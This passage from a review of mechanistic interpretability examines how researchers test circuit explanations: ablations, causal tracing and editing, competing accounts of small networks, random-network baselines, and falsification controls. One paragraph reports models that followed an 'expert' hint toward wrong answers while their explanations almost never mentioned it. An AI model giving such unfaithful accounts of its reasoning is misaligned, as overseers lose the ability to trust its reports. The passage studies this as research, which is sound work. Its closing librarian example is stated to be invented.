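| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use activations from single altered prompts instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only for whole components |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more altered prompts | Higher |
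| Use only prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The last change affects only how the score is calculated. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and by 2. Averaging the preferences before dividing gives a score of 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. When the model has almost no preference, the percentage can become enormous, and on some prompts it reached the tens of thousands. A good average can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

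Some of the disagreement arises because different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the connection look essential. Three automatic search methods based on resampling seemed to make mistakes when researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit. When adjusted to search for connections, all three perfectly recovered the circuit defined by resampling.

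The ablation therefore has to match the claim. If the circuit is supposed to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, the ablation must be able to disrupt that mechanism. To see how much a score depends on the remaining choices, researchers can vary them and look at the results for individual prompts.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Causal tracing is a form of denoising used to locate facts. Researchers add random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Space Needle" in a sentence about its city, and then restore the original activations in a few layers. In one example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The layers that bring the answer back when restored supposedly carry the fact. In 2022, this method pointed on average to early and middle MLP layers, and its inventors built ROME, an editing method that inserts a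 new fact by changing the weights of one such layer.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were easier to edit there, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME on this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

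ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted little for other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Moreover, if an edit works at almost any layer, as ROME's did, its success at one layer is not evidence that the fact was stored there.

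A dormant pathway could explain why the edits work so widely. ROME changes an MLP's output weights from $W$ to $W + ab^\top$, so an activation $x$ adds $(b^\top x)\,a$ to the output. Like a patch along one direction, the edit reads a signal along $b$ and writes it along $a$. In GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated many ROME edits by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the part of that direction that the original weights map to zero, the score for producing the new fact fell below 0.001 out of 1. An edit can therefore produce the new answer through a layer that had no part in recalling the old one.

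Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing identifies which activations carry a fact during a run, whereas a successful edit shows that changing the weights in a particular layer can alter the answer. Information accumulates in the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute.

Tracing results can also depend on the wording of the prompt. With three prompts about the Eiffel Tower, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) located "Paris" at layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only examples, and one prompt, which asks for the home of an "iconic structure", is not quite a paraphrase of the others. Before claiming that a layer stores a fact, researchers should at least repeat the tracing with several wordings and try the same edit in layers where tracing found little.

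## Can two different stories pass the same tests?

Even a sound test cannot distinguish between two explanations if both predict the same result. The clearest example comes from a task small enough for researchers to check every possible input.

### Three accounts of one small network

Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a collection like this, together with its rule for combining members, a group. Several teams trained networks with one hidden layer of neurons to output the combined result for each of the 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. The networks became almost perfectly accurate, but the teams disagreed about how the networks computed the answers.

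Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices (grids of numbers). It is possible to give every rearrangement $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. In this account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

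$$\text{score}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when $c = ab$. For the matrices that did most of the work in their main network, it equals the number of cards that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, minus one.

Ablations supported this. The directions carrying $\rho(ab)$ for those matrices accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the relevant neurons, but removing them raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 expected from guessing. Removing the directions for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ made no difference.

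In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They proposed that the network uses cosets, which are sets of related rearrangements, such as the 24 that put a chosen card in a chosen place.

Suppose the first rearrangement moves the chosen card to place $k$, and the second moves whatever is in place $j$ to the chosen place. The card ends up there exactly when $j = k$. A neuron can check this by giving each place a value, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and computing

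$$\max(0,\; v_j - v_k)$$

If the neuron fires, the card is not in the chosen place. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases where $v_j$ is smaller than $v_k$. Five cards and five places give 25 such checks, which together identify the rearrangement.

The two accounts predict much the same scores, because the number of cards that two rearrangements put in the same position equals the number of these cosets that contain both rearrangements. The ablations don't distinguish the accounts either, because useful output from coset neurons would lie along the same directions.

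Stander and colleagues therefore designed interventions to test the coset account specifically, and all of them came out as predicted. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then repeated them on networks that add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the account cannot apply:

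| Intervention | Accuracy, card networks | Accuracy, 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise that raises the neurons' inputs | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that lowers them | 98% | 83.17% |

Replacing the neurons' usual function with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases, although Stander and colleagues had said that only cosets explained this effect. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) has since described clock-addition networks in terms of "approximate cosets", a looser claim than the one these interventions were meant to test.

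### What settled it

Wu and colleagues showed that the two accounts had each found part of one structure. In the simplest case, there are five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement's matrix just swaps the points around. The values $v$ are the points' positions along a line, and all 25 checks use the same line. Each neuron lowers the scores of candidates that put its card in its place. Apart from a constant, the total penalty for candidate $c$ is

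$$P(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \max\big(0,\; v_{j_i(c)} - v_{k_i}\big)$$

Here $k_i$ is where the first rearrangement puts card $i$, and $j_i(c)$ is where the card would have to be for the second rearrangement to take it to its place in $c$. For the right answer, the two places are the same for every card, so the penalty is zero. For a wrong answer, some of the differences are not zero, and since the five differences always add up to zero, at least one is positive and the candidate is penalised.

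This also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another of the same size. The more common kind needs at least 25 neurons under this scheme, and the other needs 100.

Wu and colleagues checked the account by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the account exactly. Because this network is symmetric, one input pair is enough to establish how far the right answer's score exceeds the others on every pair. They then calculated how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right wherever the right answer's margin is larger than that possible difference.

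They tried this on 100 networks. The coset account never gave a lower bound on accuracy above 0%. The unified account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for roughly half. Many of the networks with a 0% bound departed from the account, for instance by using different lines for different neurons. Computing the bound from the unified account took about 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

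A bound of 0% does not refute an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and pessimistic choices can lower the bound to 0%. A high bound is much stronger evidence than the interventions were, because it requires the real weights to be close to the idealised ones, but it doesn't make the earlier observations false. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to one input has the form they propose exactly when it fits both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. The earlier accounts described single neurons correctly but were wrong or incomplete about how the neurons work together.

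A recent proof partly explains why everyone found these patterns. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single basic type of matrix, with its input and output weights related much as Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof covers a simplified network whose neurons square their inputs, trained on every pair.

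### Rules or rotations in addition

A similar dispute concerns how language models add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that the models use a "bag of heuristics", much like the local rules in Othello-GPT. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the two numbers to the last position of a prompt such as "226 − 68 =". MLP neurons in the middle and late layers then promote the answer. One of these neurons is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The model produces the right answer because many of these neurons each make it slightly more likely.

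About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The team assigned 91% of these to at least one type of rule. Setting all the neurons for one type of rule to zero lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. Removing neurons for several applicable rules at once did much more damage than removing the same number for rules that didn't apply.

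The labels are fairly loose, since a neuron counted as following a rule if its most active prompts overlapped with the rule's prompts by more than 60%. The rules also explain the model's mistakes poorly. Prompts the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than prompts it got right, although the total support those neurons gave to the right answer was slightly lower.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for a single procedure. The basic idea, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares to adding numbers on a clock, is to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the activations for a number $a$ with a line and four circles:

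$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The bracket contains nine numbers, including a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods $T$, and $C$ is a fitted matrix. The circle with period 10 records the last digit, and the one with period 2 records whether the number is even. The paper calls the whole shape a helix.

To test whether the models use the helix, they ran GPT-J on a prompt with a different first number and patched in activations for the original one. At the best layer, the full activations raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. The nine-number helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard nine-number summary of the activations and 3.09 for a polynomial. Fitting a helix to numbers in a scrambled order didn't work. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses these features for addition.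 However, the standard summary did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including integer division.

In their account, attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later layers read off the answer. Patching supports both the existence of the $a+b$ helix and the division of labour. But the step that turns two helices into one is what makes the procedure trigonometric, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate it. They guess that the model uses identities such as

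$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\,\cos b - \sin a\,\sin b$$

and accept that this method may be one of several in the same model.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that a few attention heads move the numbers and a small share of MLP neurons do most of the remaining computation. The accounts differ on whether a neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 is following a rule or reading the period-10 circle. Nikankin and colleagues call such periodic features a partial view of the mechanism, not a mistaken one.

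The two stories differ mainly over the middle layers. Many separate rules about last digits, evenness and size could together produce activations that a helix for $a+b$ fits well, so finding that helix doesn't show that the model computed it by adding angles. One could test this by patching in the point on the helix for a number such as 3.5, which the model never receives as a single token. If the model adds angles, the middle layers should produce the helix for $b + 3.5$, whereas there is no particular reason to expect this from rules tuned to whole numbers.

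### How many explanations fit?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) suggests that these disputes are not just the result of incomplete experiments. It lists every possible explanation of very small networks and checks which ones meet the usual criteria. More than one did. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several acceptable interpretations.

A network with two hidden neurons shows how this can happen. Let the inputs $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1, and let the network compute

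$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, b-a)$$

and answer "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above one half. It detects whether the inputs differ. One person could say that the last step checks whether *at least one* hidden neuron is on, and another that it checks whether *exactly one* is. The two neurons are never on together, so both descriptions are right on all four inputs. Copying $h_1$ from the input $(1, 0)$ into a run on $(0, 1)$ turns both on, and the network still answers "yes", which favours the first description. But somebody who rejects tests that use states the network never produces would have no way to choose.

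Two different stories can both pass a good interchange test, even on ordinary numbers. In the network that adds three digits, a layer might simply hold all three as $(x, y, z)$ before a later layer adds them. One story is that this layer stores $x+y$, and another is that it stores $y+z$. With $(1, 2, 3)$ as the base and $(2, 4, 7)$ as the source, patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the layer to $(2.5, 3.5, 3)$, and the output is 9, as the first story predicts. Patching along $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(1, 5, 6)$ and an output of 12, as the second predicts. Both stories pass on every pair of inputs, although the layer hasn't added anything yet.

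The more freedom researchers have in choosing what to patch, the more easily different stories can pass the same tests. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction with no limit on the map that translates a network's activations into a program's variables. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions, such a map can match any network to any algorithm.

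The rough reason is that a sufficiently complicated map can work like a look-up table. Suppose a layer's activations are different for every input, the network already gives the same answers as the program, and some setting of that layer produces each possible output. The map can then match each input's activations to the value the program's variable should have. When the experimenter changes that variable, the map can supply activations that lead to the output the program requires. The story then passes every test only because the map is so complicated.

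The theorem doesn't invalidate most published results, because it relies on unrestricted maps and most studies use linear ones. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, so using them adds the assumption that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption of this kind. Without one, researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map to accept for a given gain in accuracy.

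Fitting the map on some inputs and testing it on others would catch a pure look-up table, but a powerful map could learn the algorithm itself and apply it to new inputs. Researchers could also fit the same kind of map to a false story, or to a network with random weights, and count only the difference in accuracy, as they already do with probes. This comparison would show when a map is too powerful to be informative, but it would not help in the three-digit example, where both stories pass with the simplest possible maps.

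### Neurons or features

Both disputes were partly about which units to look at. Chughtai and colleagues analysed directions spread over many neurons, whereas Stander and colleagues found cosets by looking at individual neurons. Similarly, the number helix is spread over the residual stream, while the arithmetic rules belong to single neurons. So two teams can describe the same computation differently and both be accurate.

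The recent return to neurons, which Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 post for Anthropic supports, removes some of this freedom. The non-linear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, so neurons are steps in the calculation and not just one convenient way to divide it up. Researchers can also find them without training a second model, whereas the features from a sparse autoencoder depend on how it was trained. If neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, as Shone and Dunlap report, there is less reason to accept that drawback. Arora and colleagues have built a system that traces circuits from start to finish through neurons.

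But this settles the question only inside the MLPs. The residual stream has no comparable units, because each layer takes in weighted sums of the stream's numbers, and something like the helix would be hard to recognise from any single number. Choosing neurons as the units also doesn't determine how they work together. In the card networks, two teams had correctly described individual neurons before anyone could explain how the neurons jointly produced the answer.

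## What should be shown before a story is accepted?

No experiment can rule out every alternative to a story, so a standard of evidence has to specify which alternatives must be ruled out. The proposed standards differ mainly in which ones they include.

### Testing circuits against an ideal

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

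1. Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit is about as likely to score higher than the full model as to score lower.
2. Independence: after the experimenters remove the circuit, the scores of the remaining network have no statistical relationship with those of the full model.
3. Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters. To measure the effect of a useless connection, the experimenters add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its connections and record how much the score changes. They repeat this at least 1,000 times. A real connection should have a larger effect than 90% of the random ones.

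The study covers six circuits. Two belong to transformers compiled from known programs, so researchers can check the tests themselves. Of the other four, the "docstring" circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions, and the "greater-than" circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
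|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed everything are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy models.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence for a circuit than it seems. Each test assumes that the circuit is ideal unless there is enough evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. The study did not measure how often flawed circuits pass. The equivalence test also does not account for how much the circuit's scores differ from the model's. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every input fails, but one that scores far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the other half passes.

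Looser tests compare a circuit with random ones. The names and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful to GPT-2 than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Yet the experimenters could delete about half of the greater-than circuit without making it less faithful. The looser tests can therefore show that a circuit is more faithful than an arbitrary large piece of the network, but only the strict tests address whether it is complete and has no unnecessary parts.

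### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend a similar check for neural networks: run the whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the proposed mechanism, such as one with random weights. If $T$ is the score of interest and $B$ is the number of random networks, the p-value is

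$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{random}} \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the test can be cheap.

Méloux and colleagues trained probes on BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then did the same with 100 randomised copies. Every layer of the real BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In a third experiment, the probes predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M. As a baseline, the researchers kept the model's trained word embeddings and randomised the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which the random layers lowered to 0.38. The trained layers scored clearly higher than the random ones, so training them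 had made the coordinates easier to predict.

The information is present in both the real BERT and the random network. A random network passes on the words in a scrambled form, from which a probe can still pick out "terrible". The comparison only removes the reason for thinking that training put the information in the real BERT.

Automatic descriptions of features have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on randomised versions of them. They had a language model describe each feature from examples, then tested whether the description could be used to identify the words that activated the feature. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. In a control where each word got a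 new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

The control's result may arise because a random network still treats a given word consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and a description that names the word will be accurate. In later layers, the trained networks' features did respond to a wider range of words than the random networks' features. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that the usual score is inadequate, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

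Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for descriptions, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a benchmark of causal edits, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72, so even this benchmark did not show that training had found better features.

"Random" is a generous word for one of their three baselines, though. It lets each feature's direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity with a random starting direction $r$ stays at 0.8 or above. That permits

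$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

for any direction $u$ at right angles to $r$, so $v$ can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction worth finding. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The other two baselines, which fix half of the autoencoder's weights completely, are fairer tests of what random parts can do.

### Wording and assumptions

A baseline cannot help if the claim is ambiguous. In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues proposed that the wording of each claim should match the rung of Pearl's causal ladder that the evidence supports. Under this rule, researchers who can steer a model towards refusal along some direction could not write that the model represents refusal along that direction without further evidence, such as evidence that the direction works on other kinds of prompt and combines predictably with other edits. The rule would catch exaggerated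 claims but not false claims made in modest language.

Joshi and colleagues treat whether a component was necessary on a particular prompt as a top-rung question, the kind for which evidence is hardest to get. That seems too pessimistic for neural networks. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but researchers can run the same prompt both with and without an edit. As Asiaee notes, a network's output is fixed once the input and the edit are fixed. Questions about concepts are harder, such as what the model would have done if the request had seemed harmless, because many different edits could count as that change.

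*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu, May 2026) makes a related proposal. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which a result supports the stated conclusion rather than a different one. For example, activation patching assumes that the patch did not open a dormant pathway. Under the proposal, researchers would number their assumptions. For each core assumption, they would test it, show how the conclusion would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.

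To show the need, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, including the original study of the names circuit and the one by Makelov and colleagues on dormant pathways:

| What they looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section setting out the assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could falsify an assumption | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A clear separation between good scores and the assumptions behind the causal claim | 2 | 3 | 5 |

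One person did the coding, and some of it looks harsh. The names paper is coded as having no falsifying test, although it checked whether its circuit was complete, and completeness is on Lin and Liu's own list of assumptions. A follow-up audit of 30 further records also found no section on assumptions, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could not appear. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions was low, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit is reasonable evidence that authors rarely set out their assumptions in one place, but poor evidence that they leave those assumptions untested.

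Disclosure wouldn't rule out any story by itself, since an assumption can be both disclosed and false. It would tell critics what to test.

### Checklists, error margins and falsifiers

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) calls for the field to develop shared guidelines and a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results that now get lost in chat servers and private messages. It also pairs common failings with checks. Researchers who show hand-picked examples should also report a random sample and the failure cases, and those who rely on a probe should follow it with an intervention.

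Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and their opening example, the dispute over the card networks, supports this. An auditor using the checklist could have ticked the box for causal evidence because Stander and colleagues had run interventions. The auditor could not have learned from a general checklist to try the same interventions on a clock-addition network.

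Asiaee's July proposal deals with chance. An ordinary margin of error is too narrow if researchers stop testing when the score looks good, whereas a confidence sequence stays valid however often they look. In its simplest form, the margin after $n$ tests is

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the total permitted chance of error, spread over all possible stopping points. With 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 4,170 tests, compared with 738 when researchers fix the number in advance. A more refined version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. All of this rules out lucky scores. It gives no protection against measuring the wrong thing precisely.

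The September proposal comes closest to saying which comparison to make. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, pairs every favourable result with a control that goes through the same procedure but contains no information about the variable in question. The evidence for the claim is the difference between the two effects:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(\text{real edit}) - \Delta(\text{control edit})$$

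The test case was whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the expert. The computation behind the explanations may have used this hint without naming it.

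In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the hinted option with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Editing the activations along it changed the explanation's next-word probabilities more than editing along a random direction with similar geometry. Many studies would have stopped at this comparison, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the effect, so at most about two-fifths of the effect could depend on which option the hint named.

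Eftekharizadeh also fixed the layer, the controls and the decision rules before looking at the test data, and used that data only once. Otherwise researchers can keep trying layers until one works. A failed control means only that the claim is "not established", because the network might use the information through a route nobody tested.

### Is usefulness a better test?

Requiring papers to meet these standards before publication would have kept out much valuable work. The names circuit fails all three formal tests, and the simple account of induction heads did badly under causal scrubbing, but both still pointed later researchers to the right heads. Barez and colleagues recommend evaluating methods on five dimensions, including stability across random seeds and paraphrases, but they accept that this may take too many resources for large studies and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.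 Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their requirements because its purpose is to generate hypotheses.

A more radical view is that completeness is the wrong goal. Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 for choosing tasks where success would be a step towards something people ultimately want, and judging interpretability by whether it helps. On this view, a rough account of refusal that helps to stop jailbreaks is worth more than a perfect account of bracket matching. Usefulness can also be measured. Barez and colleagues suggest asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs:

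$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

Méloux and colleagues reply that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline. Here, a second group could receive an equally readable explanation of a different network. If that group's predictions improved as much as the first group's, the first group's improvement would not be due to the content of its explanation.

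Joshi and colleagues object that success on a chosen task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out mechanisms that would pass the task but fail at the goal. They cite probes that were built on autoencoder features and stopped working when the kind of data changed.

Usefulness is a good test of a tool, but a tool can work even when the story behind it is wrong. ROME's edits, for example, worked at layers where causal tracing had found little. Someone who only wants to change a fact doesn't need a story about where the model stored it. The story matters, and stricter evidence for it is worth the effort, when people rely on it in situations where they can't try the tool first.

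### Requirements for the four claims

It makes sense, then, to ask for more evidence as the claim gets stronger:

1. *The information is present.* A simple probe reads it from new examples, and does much better than on shuffled labels. Anyone who adds that the network computed the information must also beat the same probe on networks with random layers.
2. *It is used.* Editing the information changes the output in the particular way the story predicts, and by clearly more than an equally large edit fitted to scrambled labels. Any effect beyond that of replacing the whole activation doesn't count.
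3. *It is computed in the way described.* The researchers name a plausible rival procedure, find a test on which the two disagree, and write down both predictions before running it.
4. *This explains the behaviour over a stated range.* The researchers define the range, test a random sample from it, and report the margin of error, the failures and how much remains unexplained.

The following example and its numbers are invented. A small transformer has learned to predict a librarian's replies from transcripts of conversations at the desk. Borrowers may have up to five books on loan, and the model nearly always predicts a refusal when someone asks for a sixth. A researcher proposes that the model keeps a running count, adding one for each loan and subtracting one for each return.

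A linear probe on layer 6 predicts the number of loans with 96% accuracy on new transcripts, and does no better than guessing on shuffled labels. On 20 copies of the network with random layers, the best probe reaches 71%, partly because longer transcripts tend to contain more loans. No copy reaches 96%, so $p$ is 0.048 and the first claim stands.

Next, the researcher takes transcripts where the reader has two books and, at the next request, moves the layer-6 activations along the probe's direction to the value for five books. Refusals rise from 2% to 81%. The refusal rate is 9% after an equally large edit along a direction fitted to scrambled labels, and 88% when the whole activation is replaced with one from a five-book transcript, so the second claim also holds.

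The third is harder, because the model could get the same number by adding up all the loans and returns only when the reader asks for another book. Both procedures give the same answer on every transcript, so ordinary inputs can't distinguish them. The researcher therefore takes a transcript in which the reader has two books and replaces the activations of a line in the middle, at every layer, with those from a transcript that has the same line in the same place but three more books on loan by then. If each line passes a running count to the next, the count should reach five and the model should refuse. If the model adds everything up at the end, it should lend the book. It lends the book in 97% of cases. This result doesn't establish the running count, and it supports adding up at the end, because the model would have refused if that procedure were wrong in the way the test checks.

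For the fourth claim, she had limited the story to transcripts of up to 40 lines with one reader. She draws 738 new transcripts of this kind at random, a number she fixed in advance. In each, she sets the loan count in layer 6 to a random value and checks the reply. The reply matches the prediction in 93% of the transcripts, give or take 5 percentage points. With two readers in the same transcript, the match rate drops to 61%.

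She can now report that, in transcripts of up to 40 lines with one reader, the model calculates how many books are on loan and uses that number to decide whether to lend another. She has no evidence that it keeps a running count, and she does not yet know how it calculates the number.
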